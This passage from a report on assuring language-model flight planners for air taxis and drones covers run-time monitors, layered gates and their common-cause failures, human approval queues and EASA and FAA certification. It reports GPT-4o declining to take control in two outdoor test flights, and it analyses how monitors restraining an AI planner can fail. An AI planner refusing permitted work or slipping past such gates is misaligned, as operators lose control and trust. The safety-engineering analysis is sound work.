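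Most of this improvement concerns efficiency. Repeat visits made up 64% of the problems the filter corrected, and battery safety only 24%. The simulated aircraft weighs 1,815 kilograms, a figure from a NASA report on a Joby air taxi. But the map is flat and only a kilometre wide, so the aircraft would cross it in 14 seconds at the listed speed. Ahn and colleagues did not compare the system with a conventional delivery planner or prove that the filter's replacement actions are always safe.

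A demonstration at a 2025 workshop of SERC, a US systems engineering research centre, came closest to run-time assurance. Harris (2025), in *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs*, described a small drone with a safety module that works independently of the main controller and can take over the steering. In one scenario, the module predicted a conflict with another aircraft, turned the drone east and then let it finish its mission. In another, the module made many small corrections to keep the drone inside a narrow corridor.

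In the summary, Harris names a language model as the controller in only one of four scenarios, a search in which the module prevented any breach of the restrictions. Harris does not report the number of runs, and co-founded the company behind the module. The resulting requirements are more useful to an air taxi designer. They include proof that each recovery action makes the aircraft safe after the type of violation it is meant for, a limit on how long the module takes to decide, and a way to avoid switching back and forth so often that the aircraft becomes unstable. The language model must also be able to continue after the module denies a command.

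### From a cage to a city

DroneServer's real quadcopters weighed less than 250 grams and flew inside a netted cage about 6 metres across. They had a 3-metre ceiling and a speed limit of 2 metres per second, and a safety pilot could cut the motors. Of the 27 scored flights, 25 passed. In a separate flight test, a script sent a drone a command to fly to a point 30 metres outside the fence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and then landed normally.

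Speed makes this much harder for an air taxi. If both aircraft can brake at 2 metres per second squared, the drone stops within 1 metre, while an air taxi at 120 knots needs about 950 metres (*v*² / (2*a*)). Checking that a target lies inside the fence works well in the cage, but an air taxi's monitor must also check that the aircraft can turn or stop before it reaches the boundary.

At least one team has tested a language model outdoors with larger drones. In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan (2026) used GPT-4o to coordinate three quad-planes, which take off vertically and cruise on wings. An independent team observed all four test flights, and each aircraft had a safety pilot who launched it and then handed over control.

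| Flight | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The drones flew their routes, but wind made one miss its last waypoint. It did not start its automatic return, so a person had to take over |
| 2 | The model declined to take control because it judged that safety conditions were not met |
| 3 | The same thing happened, despite changes to the code |
| 4 | After changes to the prompt, the mission succeeded. The model also carried out an unplanned order to bring one drone home and give its waypoints to another |

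Ludwig and colleagues suspect that a discrepancy in the reported altitude caused the refusals. Their extensive simulations had not revealed the problem. The refusals were harmless because the safety pilots still had control.

Newer models are more capable, but they can still misread their surroundings. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Claude Fable 5 had to use a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. It followed the person more closely than the reference software did, but it flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. In simulation, its best of ten runs matched the reference software on four of five tasks, but its average matched on only three, so a gate has to handle the model's bad runs as well as its best one.

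The findings about timing and false reports probably apply to air taxis too, because they come from how a language model uses functions and reads the replies. The model has no clock, whatever the size of the aircraft, and the case for keeping the geofence outside the model doesn't depend on size either. The pass rates transfer much less well, since these drones carried no passengers and most could hover or land almost anywhere in their test area.

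### Did anyone test a busy reviewer or a late approval?

None of these experiments measured how well a person reviews plans when many requests arrive, or started a fallback because a person's approval came late. *SkySim* and Park and colleagues' system do both have a fallback for late replies from the language model.

Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations*, tested software that checks a language model's plans in search-and-rescue scenarios. When a drone finds a clue, such as a lost mitten, the model proposes where to search next. The separate checking software estimates how likely the missing person is to be there, then accepts the plan, rejects it or sends it to a human reviewer.

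When the clue lay within the expected search area, the gate accepted 53% of plans, sent 43% to a person and rejected 5%. These figures come from written scenarios, and nobody had to answer the requests for review. If a gate sent one reviewer 43% of the plans from the earlier twelve-aircraft example, that person would receive about 46 requests an hour. About 29% of the answers would take longer than a minute, according to the queue formula.

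The gate accepted more plans after adding the new clue to its map, which would reduce the reviewer's workload. But it adds a clue only if the language model judges it relevant, so if the model misjudges a clue, the gate may become more likely to approve the resulting search. The gate's calculation also averaged about a minute for the largest region, so an air taxi would need a faster version.

When the model declined to take control during Ludwig and colleagues' outdoor flights, the operator kept repeating the command, which had not happened in simulation. The researchers concluded that operators need clearer confirmations and another way to take control. They did not measure the operator's workload or response time.

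*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated system that turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. Its proposed next steps include flying physical drones and studying planning time, workload and error detection to measure the burden on the people who approve the plans.

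## How do several checks fail together?

None of those experiments put the same unsafe plans through a rule check, a feasibility check and a human reviewer, so they don't show how often an unsafe plan gets past all three. If each check missed 10% of unsafe plans, and the misses were independent, all three would miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or one unsafe plan in a thousand.

Multiplication works only if the gates fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several safeguards at the same time. Suppose a shared fault blinds all three gates in 5% of cases, while each gate still misses 10% of unsafe plans overall. In the remaining cases, each gate misses a share *q*, where

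0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10,

so *q* is 5.3%. The share that all three miss is

0.05 + 0.95*q*³ = 5.01%,

fifty times the first estimate. Engineers who tested each gate separately would measure 10% either way and could not tell the two situations apart.

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show which improvements would help:

| Change to the design | Unsafe plans that pass every gate |
|---|---|
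| None | 5.01% |
| Halve *q*, each gate's own miss rate | 5.00% |
| Add a fourth gate with the same blind spot | 5.00% |
| Add a fourth, independent gate that misses 10% | 0.50% |
| Cut the shared fault from 5% of cases to 1% | 1.01% |

Gates can also fail together without any fault, because some unsafe plans are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose each gate misses 1% of the obvious half of unsafe plans and 19% of the subtle half. Each gate still misses 10% on average, but 0.34% of unsafe plans now pass all three, more than three times the 0.1% estimated by multiplying the average miss rates.

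### One map, one link, one model

If an outdated map lacks the no-fly zone on the way to vertiport B, the rule check can miss a violation. If the planner and the supervisor's dashboard use the same map, the planner also draws the direct route through the zone, and the supervisor sees a clear path. Feasibility confirmation does not help, because cameras and radar detect aircraft and cranes but not legal boundaries.

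A shared data link can also cause several gates to fail. A slow link is harder to notice than a broken one. If traffic reports reach the aircraft and the supervisor's screen 40 seconds late, the feasibility check and the supervisor both rely on the same outdated traffic data. A helicopter at 90 knots travels a nautical mile in that time. The approval may then arrive late over the same link.

Sadik and colleagues write that their design avoids single-point failures, such as a control tower outage. But the same language model writes the plans and takes part in both automated checks, one against airspace rules and the other against live weather and airspace data. If it misread a boundary and also wrote the dashboard summary, it could pass the error on to the supervisor. The design tunes the model separately for each holon's role, but the tuned versions may still make the same mistakes.

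*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out what a monitor may safely share with the component it checks. In its example, a simulated driverless car, a learned system detects obstacles and drives, and a simpler lidar-based monitor brakes if that system misses one. The paper proves that the monitor loses its guarantee if it uses data from an earlier step that also feeds the learned detector.

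Suppose a fault in that earlier step has corrupted the detector. A monitor with separate data still catches the detector's error. If the monitor shares the detector's data, the error affects the driving without being caught with probability *f*₁*f*₃, where *f*₁ is the chance that a detector error affects the driving and *f*₃ is the chance that the shared fault also misleads the monitor. If both are 50%, the risk is 25% with shared data, compared with zero with separate data. A rule check that reads the planner's own list of no-fly zones has the same weakness.

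The proof lets the monitor use learned outputs that don't feed the detector, such as lane positions, which help it ignore obstacles in other lanes. But Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails and that obstacles stand still. In their test system, one neural network estimates both lanes and obstacles from the same cameras and lidar, so a sensor fault could corrupt both outputs. The guarantee would not cover such a fault.

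### Failures between the gates

An aircraft can also fly an unsafe plan when every check works as designed. Suppose the supervisor approves the corrected route to B, which goes around the no-fly zone through a waypoint at (4, 1). Half a minute later, the planner drops the waypoint to save energy. If the system has recorded only that "the diversion to B" is approved, the new route still counts as approved, and the aircraft flies straight through the zone.

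The designers of each gate may also assume that another gate makes a particular check. Suppose the clearance to enter controlled airspace expires at 14:05. The rule check finds the clearance valid at 14:03 and passes the plan, but the supervisor doesn't approve it until 14:06. The feasibility check then runs again, but its designers left clearances to the rule check, so it covers only traffic, energy and the pad, and the expired clearance goes undetected.

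False refusals by one gate can make the next one less reliable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are unsafe, and an automated gate refuses 9 of those and 20% of the safe ones. That 20% is near the low end of the 17% to 49% of suitable sites that models rejected in Hua and colleagues' landing-site test. Of the gate's 207 refusals, 198 would be wrong. A reviewer who overrode every refusal would be right 96% of the time but would release nine unsafe plans. A reviewer who has learned to distrust the gate can therefore be as dangerous as one with automation bias.

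### Conflicting orders: the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, led the official investigation. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

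| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe of the conflict. He tries to phone the responsible centre, in Zurich, but cannot get through |
| 21:34:42 | The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew: "descend flight level 350, expedite, I have crossing traffic" |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing |
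| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out TCAS's command to climb, but the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down." According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS.

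Each crew was following its training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing operator's manual instructed pilots to follow TCAS. A similar accident had nearly happened in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed despite a TCAS command to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had commanded. The 747's last-second manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

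A common cause had also weakened the safeguards on the ground at Zurich. Maintenance that night had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system, and the backup telephone was faulty. The controller did not know the visual alert was off, because his equipment did not show this. He was handling two workstations alone while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

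In October 2002, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, require pilots to follow TCAS commands even if a controller contradicts them. ICAO strengthened its procedures on following a command and never manoeuvring against it, and added a standard for what airlines' operations manuals must contain on collision avoidance. According to the FAA, these changes took effect on 27 November 2003.

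An air taxi needs a similar order of precedence before its first flight. If the detect-and-avoid system commands a descent while the supervisor commands level flight, the aircraft should descend and report this automatically. The BFU recommended that TCAS commands be sent to controllers automatically, because the Boeing crew's radio message came 23 seconds after the command and did not get through. Designers also have to settle less obvious conflicts, such as an avoidance turn that would cross a geofence. Avoiding an imminent collision should normally take priority over staying within a legal boundary, but not if the boundary surrounds a building or a crane.

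### What can engineers prove about a human-machine team?

Engineers can find some of these failures before flight by analysing the person and the machine as one system. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, did this for an air taxi with a pilot and an automated copilot. The copilot follows explicit rules written in Soar, a system modelled on human reasoning, and contains no language model. The pilot has the final say on every decision. The researchers simulated two emergencies:

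- **Unreliable sensor:** tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The copilot notices that the GPS position disagrees with those from lidar and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's own motion. It warns the pilot, who accepts or rejects the warning.
- **Aborted landing:** the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the pad and calls off the landing. The copilot reminds the pilot about the GPS fault, then proposes another landing site and gives its reasons. The pilot accepts it or chooses an alternative.

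The researchers wrote down what the pilot and copilot must each do, and used a tool called AGREE to prove that nine properties of the team follow. For example, if the pilot rejects a warning about a sensor, the aircraft keeps using it. An unreliable sensor can stay in use only if the pilot rejected the warning, the fault has only just appeared, or no reliable sensor was available.

They also had to show that the copilot's software meets the proof's requirements. They translated the software's rules for a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations, and ran 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the landing.

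The analysis and simulations revealed nine errors, some at the boundaries between components. The copilot missed the pilot's answer to a sensor warning because other software was handling it. The copilot also recommended a replacement sensor without checking that it was reliable, although the team model required that check. One wrongly declared variable made properties pass that should have failed, so a modelling mistake can produce a false proof.

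The proof assumes that the pilot answers every sensor warning in the model's next time step. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave late and missing answers to future work, so the proof doesn't cover the cases that an air taxi's approval deadline is meant to handle. The proved property also guarantees the pilot's authority but not a safe flight. If the pilot wrongly rejects a warning, the property requires the aircraft to keep using the faulty sensor.

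A common-cause failure could also satisfy all nine properties. The copilot rates a sensor as reliable if its position agrees closely enough with at least one other sensor's. If the inertial unit takes corrections from GPS, both may drift together and still agree. The copilot would then rate the lidar as unreliable even though its position is correct.

This method needs explicit rules that engineers can translate, and a language-model planner has none. Engineers could still prove properties of the gates around the planner, but only for failures they have modeled, such as a lost link or an answer that never comes.

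### Should a validated reference make the final decision?

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that a learned model should never decide what counts as safe. They developed GURU at the company MSBAI, so they have an interest in that conclusion. In their design, learned models propose and rank actions, and a rules engine can veto any action that breaks a hard limit. A validated reference, such as a physics solver or a tested collision-avoidance algorithm, makes the final decision. Language models only translate people's requests and help people review evidence.

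A learned planner and a learned checker trained on related data can make the same mistake, which is called a common-cause failure. A model's stated confidence is least reliable in conditions unlike its training data. In one airflow simulation, a model reported 90% confidence in settings that then failed. The physics solver caught the failure, but none of the learned models did.

The evidence from aviation is much more limited. In GURU's airspace prototype, NASA's detect-and-avoid software, DAIDALUS, sets the alert level. The developers replayed a past event with falling debris alongside recorded air traffic. Of 42 selected flights, 21 crossed the modelled danger areas. The system accepted alternative routes for 8 of these and flagged 13 for review. Grosvenor and colleagues do not present this as a measure of performance. They have not yet verified that the aircraft stay safely apart in their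 simulations of aircraft teams.

The GURU paper acknowledges that the best language-model systems also call external checkers. But the comparisons it cites in GURU's favour don't include a language model with an equally strict external veto. The evidence is therefore stronger for having an external veto than for choosing GURU over other designs that have one.

Their principle works for requirements that have a validated reference, such as geometry for no-fly zones and a tested algorithm for traffic. Careless flying and undue hazard have no comparable reference, so a person still has to judge those.

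### How can designers separate the failures?

Using different data sources helps if they are independent. The rule check can take restrictions directly from the official source while the planner uses its own copy, and the system can withhold approval if the two disagree. But two map suppliers may copy the same official data, so an error there would reach both. Comparing sources also causes more false refusals, because one copy will often update before the other. Sensors, such as the lidar in the MK30 crashes, need a cross-check by a different physical method.

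To stop a plan from changing after approval, the system can tie each approval to one exact plan. The supervisor's console computes a cryptographic hash of the plan's waypoints, altitudes, speeds and expiry time. The hash is a short code that in practice changes whenever any of these do. The console signs the code, and the aircraft recomputes it before flying the plan. If the planner dropped the waypoint at (4, 1) after approval, the codes would not match and the aircraft would reject the plan. The console must also draw its map from the plan it signs, or the supervisor may approve a different route from the one on the screen.

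An exact match is too strict if the air taxi has to slow down for a helicopter. The supervisor could instead approve a corridor and a range of speeds, but the gates would then have to check everything inside those limits. The corrected route exceeds the required margin by only about 120 metres, so the corridor could extend at most that far towards the no-fly zone.

The approval channel that bypasses the planner should preferably also use a different link from the sensor data. Two links can still fail together if they share an antenna, a power supply or a mobile network. A backup also needs regular testing, as the faulty telephone in Zurich showed. Even a separate channel that works perfectly does not prevent a supervisor's mistakes.

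Fault-injection tests check the whole chain by introducing faults deliberately:

| Injected fault | Safe result |
|---|---|
| The map lacks the newest no-fly zone | The rule check detects the old data and gives no verdict |
| Traffic data arrives 40 seconds late | The screen shows the data's age, and the feasibility check rejects it |
| The planner changes the route after approval | The aircraft rejects the new route and keeps its fallback |
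| The planner falsely reports success in reserving a pad | The screen shows the vertiport's own record instead |
| The supervisor contradicts an avoidance manoeuvre | The aircraft completes the manoeuvre and reports it |
| The link fails while a request is waiting | The aircraft begins its stored fallback |

Engineers should also inject faults together, such as an old map and a slow link during a vertiport closure, and count how often an unsafe plan passes every check. Separate error rates don't show how often the checks fail together. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of unsafe plans get through, engineers would have to test about 3,000 unsafe plans and see none pass. The automated checks would stop most of these. The rest should reach human reviewers mixed with safe plans, so that rejecting everything doesn't count as success. The result would apply only to the kinds of faults and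 plans in the test.

The tests should include backup modes as well as normal operation. The FAA replayed the Überlingen collision in its own air traffic control simulator. The main radar system would have warned controllers in time, but the backup systems had no conflict alert.

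## What do regulators accept today?

Even if an operator has run all of these tests, a regulator still has to approve the aircraft, the operation and, in some form, the software that plans the flights before the operator can fly. Holding one of these approvals does not grant the others.

The US approves an aircraft's design, including its built-in software, through a type certificate. A company that carries paying passengers on demand also needs an operating certificate under Part 135 of the federal aviation rules, which covers areas such as training, manuals and control of flights. Even with every certificate, a company may have to wait for permission to sell tickets, as EHang has in Hefei, China.

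Planning software doesn't usually get a certificate of its own. Regulators assess it as part of the aircraft if the aircraft depends on it, or as part of the operator's procedures if staff use it on the ground. The evidence that a language-model planner needs therefore depends on its job:

| Role | What happens to its plan | Approvals affected | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preflight adviser | Staff and other software check it before take-off | Operation | Possible if the checks are complete and independent |
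| In-flight adviser | The supervisor accepts or refuses it during the flight | Operation, and usually the aircraft | The closest precedent is a small neural network that advises pilots on altitude |
| Source of commands | The aircraft flies it | Aircraft and operation, with evidence for the planner itself | Draft European guidance would allow it only where errors have slight effects |

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, explained how it would treat a ground-based advisory tool. If other means fully and independently verify the tool's output, it might not need qualification, a formal demonstration that people can rely on it. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

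The word "fully" makes the requirement hard to meet. Software can verify that a route avoids every no-fly zone, but it returns "not tested" for careless operation. A dispatcher would have to check for careless operation by examining the route itself, because reading the planner's own summary is not independent verification.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to a person:

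| Level | The AI's part | Example for the air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts old weather records |
| 1 | Supports a person's information, analysis or decision | Suggests vertiport B to the supervisor |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Starts towards B while the supervisor watches and can override |
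| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Chooses B and flies there by itself |

Sadik and colleagues' planner would work at several levels. It is at Level 1 when the supervisor must approve the diversion, because it is only supporting a decision. When it changes the speed without asking, it is at Level 2 if the supervisor is overseeing that flight and at Level 3 if nobody is. An operator that narrows its definition of "high-risk" to shorten the queue therefore moves more of the planner's decisions to a higher level.

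Level 3 has two parts, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance. At 3A, a person watches from a distance and steps in when the system raises an alert, and at 3B, no person takes part. Ramos Silva and Burke think DroneServer would most likely count as 3A, which EASA illustrates with one operator supervising a fleet of uncrewed aircraft. Level 3A depends heavily on alerts, and pilots in NASA's multi-drone simulation reacted well to alarms but neglected a task that had none.

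The guidance for Level 3 is still a draft. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI in June and took comments until 12 August. The previous issue, from 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. The new one adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit logic and knowledge. A concept paper is non-binding guidance on the evidence EASA is likely to want from companies.

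Formal rulemaking is further behind. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for consultation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) quotes the proposal's aim as preparing for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. By September 2026, EASA was working on applying the framework to particular areas of aviation and to Level 3, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

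### How much could a language model do under the draft?

According to Ramos Silva and Burke, Issue 03 is the only regulator's guidance that covers language models. It treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component because the company installing it cannot control its design. Ramos Silva and Burke say EASA would accept such a model only up to development assurance level D, and only if it contributes to no hazard worse than a slight reduction in safety. The blog post also reports "strict criticality limits" for off-the-shelf models but does not name the level.

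Development assurance levels run from A to E. Engineers first assess how bad the consequences could be if a function failed or had a design error. The worse the consequences, the more evidence they have to produce. The air taxi examples below are illustrations, since a real safety assessment would decide each case.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Possible air taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft and several deaths | The battery runs out over the city |
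| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few serious or fatal injuries | The aircraft narrowly misses a crane |
| C | Major: a significant loss of margin or a much heavier workload | The aircraft has to use part of its energy reserve |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of margin or slightly more work | The aircraft makes a short detour with energy to spare |
| E | No effect on safety | The cabin screen shows the wrong arrival time |

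Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, level D is the lowest level that requires any evidence. A developer has to meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. The level also limits what a planner may do, so it would make no sense to let one certified only to level D choose where to land passengers when the battery is low.

A plan to fly to a full vertiport might be catastrophic if the aircraft carried it out, but it would only cause a delay if an independent gate always stopped it. ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, takes some account of this independence. If two independent functions would both have to fail before a catastrophe, engineers can develop one of them to a lower level, but no lower than C. Even with the gates, a language-model planner at level D would therefore be one level too low.

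Designers can avoid this problem only by assuming that the planner will sometimes write dangerous plans and relying entirely on other components to prevent harm. Ramos Silva and Burke reach much the same conclusion. Safety claims for an operational version of their system could rest only on an assured monitor and an assured means of stopping the aircraft, not on the model. The monitor in their prototype has no such assurance.

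According to the blog post, EASA also proposes that applicants who show their AI makes flying safer overall could have the required assurance level reduced by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A language-model planner would probably gain little from this, because the limit on the hazards it may contribute to would still apply.

### Why is there no standard yet?

Under existing standards, engineers trace each piece of software back to a written requirement and measure how much of the code their tests run. Neither method works well for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can identify a requirement by reading the network's numerical weights. Every input also uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while providing almost no evidence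 that the network works correctly.

The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aviation. It was still a draft in November 2026. ELISA's June 2026 workshop slides, *AI-based Tooling*, give the end of 2026 as the planned publication date.

Publication would do little for language-model planners. Ramos Silva and Burke report that the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers, and only models that do not change in service. Developers train large language models mostly to predict the next piece of text, and then often use reinforcement learning. A model that runs in its provider's cloud may also change when the provider updates it. A newer model can plan worse, as in FRAMe, where the newest of the four models wrote the fewest valid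 routes.

The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap is a strategy, and companies cannot apply for approval under it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to use existing safety processes wherever they work, start with functions that can do little harm, and approve "learned" systems, which stay fixed, before "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. The FAA also sees small drones and cargo flights as ways to gain experience.

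In an early case, Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, followed this plan for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. The stakes are low (level D) because the pilot always decides, and Collins chose the function for that reason. The company described the network, its training data, its test results and the conditions it was meant for, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

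The case is encouraging for an in-flight adviser, but the network does a much narrower job than a language model would. Its inputs and outputs are numbers within set ranges, and engineers can compare its recommendations with those of the algorithm it replaces. When a planner proposes a diversion in response to "I'm running late", engineers can't list every possible input, and there is often no single correct answer. A bad diversion could also put the last reachable pad out of the air taxi's range, which is more serious than the wasted fuel that usually results from a bad altitude recommendation.

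Europe instead wrote general guidance before approving applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first accept only supervised learning, and no machine-learning components at levels A or B. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun alerts as the likely first application and traffic detection as the next. Both tasks are much more narrowly defined than a language-model planner's.

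### US rules for air taxis and drones

Piloted air taxis have a path to approval in the United States, although no manufacturer has completed it. The FAA has special rules for powered-lift aircraft and their pilots, and in 2025 it released guidance on certifying the aircraft. The operating rules are written for piloted aircraft, so a pilotless air taxi like Boeing's would need further exemptions or new rules even if it used no language model.

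Small drones follow different rules. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that, with limited exceptions, someone on the ground has to be able to see the aircraft. Companies that want to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) have needed individual permissions, and delivery companies can apply for the same kind of Part 135 certificate as small airlines. Seven drone operators have one, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

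The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case work with standard rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the August 2025 proposal, the aircraft would largely fly themselves. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall operation, while flight coordinators would oversee flights and intervene when necessary. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that operators would have to train their staff, make sure they are fit for duty and protect their systems against cyberattacks.

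The FAA had not finalized Part 108 by the start of December 2026. DroneXL (2026) puts the deadline at 1 February, counting from President Trump's executive order of June 2025, while DLA Piper puts it at 2 April, counting from the proposal. The FAA missed both dates. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the agency sent a final version to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 3 December, with another deadline close.

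The most disputed question is whether a crewed aircraft would sometimes have to give way to a drone, which DroneXL describes as a reversal of a basic rule of the air. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that the FAA asked for more comments on this question, position broadcasts, and detect and avoid in January 2026. Nobody can write a reliable rule check for Part 108 until the final text is public, because a manoeuvre that is legal under one version may be illegal under another.

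Even a final Part 108 would not authorise air taxis. The training company Pilot Institute lists uses that include deliveries, farming, inspection and surveying, but not carrying passengers. The rule could still help air taxis indirectly, because a delivery company could gather a flight record for a planner and its gates with no one on board.

### How Europe assesses a drone flight

European operators use SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, for many drone flights that are too risky for the simplest category. In outline, it works like this:

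1. The operator describes the aircraft, the route and the procedures.
2. The operator rates the ground risk, mainly from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
3. The operator rates the air risk, meaning the chance of meeting other aircraft.
4. After credit for measures that reduce these risks, the two ratings together give an assurance level from I to VI.
5. That level determines how much evidence the operator needs on matters such as design, maintenance and training. The operator also has to show that a drone that goes out of control will not endanger neighbouring areas.

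The national authority then assesses the case and authorises the operation, while EASA is responsible for verifying the drone's design, so even a drone operation may need approval from both.

SORA rates the risk of the flight, not the capability of the planner. An operator needs less evidence to use a language model over empty fields than to use the same model over a town. For either flight, a proven geofence would help the application more than a high score on a planning benchmark. But an air taxi operator could not rely on a SORA approval, because Europe puts flights that carry people in a separate "certified" category, with rules closer to those for ordinary aircraft.

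### AI advice in US air traffic control

The FAA also has to decide how far to trust AI in its own work. In *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, Rose (2026) reports an $875 million effort to make US airspace more efficient. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart, so the AI is an adviser, and there is no reason to assume it is a language model.

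Critics told Rose that the effort would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems. Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, was sceptical about introducing the tool at airports around Washington, the site of the fatal collision of January 2025. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford discussed it with him directly, and Beyer said the "good conversation" had eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. This political reassurance is weaker support for the tool than evidence of how it performs.

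The arrangement is a useful model for the air taxi only if its supervisor has enough time. A controller who gets poor advice on traffic can still keep two aircraft apart by the usual methods, but the air taxi's supervisor has about two and a half minutes to judge a diversion and may have no other way to check whether the pad at B is free.

### Which gates could carry safety credit?

Safety credit means that a regulator counts a component when judging whether the aircraft is safe enough. A gate may be useful even if it gets no safety credit. One example would be a language model that explains a refusal in plain English.

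| Part of the design | Could it carry credit? | What the operator would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner | No, for anything beyond slight effects | That the other parts keep the aircraft safe whatever it proposes |
| Rule check in ordinary code | Yes | Correct code, current official data and a clear list of rules it does not test |
| Rule check by a language model | No, for the same reason as the planner | Not applicable |
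| Energy calculation and detect and avoid | Yes | Measured performance of this aircraft and its sensors |
| Image recognition by a neural network | Perhaps, for limited tasks | Representative training data and tests in the conditions of use |
| Human approval | Some | That people can judge the plan in the time available, including on a bad day |
| Stored fallback | Yes | That it stays feasible and needs neither the planner nor the link |

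EASA does not count a program with hand-written rules as AI, so engineers can assure it by established methods without waiting for ED-324. The same applies to the software that counts down to the approval deadline and starts the fallback. That software would have to meet the assurance level required for the hazard, which could be Level A for a passenger aircraft.

For the highest level of automation, EASA's draft describes a similar arrangement, in which an "operational oversight system" monitors the AI, restrains or overrides it when necessary, and alerts the operator. This system must be independent of the AI in both function and technology. If Sadik and colleagues' language model checked its own routes for airspace compliance, the check would not be independent. DroneServer's checks are separate from the model and do restrain it, but they don't alert anyone. They also mostly refuse commands,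 whereas ASTM F3269 requires handing control to a recovery function.

Human approval is the hardest safeguard to credit. EASA tells regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. By the earlier queue estimate, a supervisor who receives 1.2 requests a minute would answer 13.5% of them after the circling deadline. An operator therefore could not claim that a person reviews every risky diversion in time, but it could claim that no such diversion begins without a person's approval, which the software can enforce, and that the fallback is safe when approval doesn't come.

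### Who answers for a wrong approval, or for silence?

Regulators have not settled who remains responsible for a decision when advanced automation is involved. EASA lists this among the questions that authorities should put to applicants. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) raises a related problem with air taxis, which may be able to calculate a new route in flight without clear authority to choose it.

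Existing U.S. rules and guidance offer a starting point for assigning responsibility. Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, and Part 135 makes the company responsible for operational control. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against treating AI as a person and holds the people who design and develop it accountable. None of these documents was written for a supervisor who must approve a language model's plan for one aircraft while two others wait.

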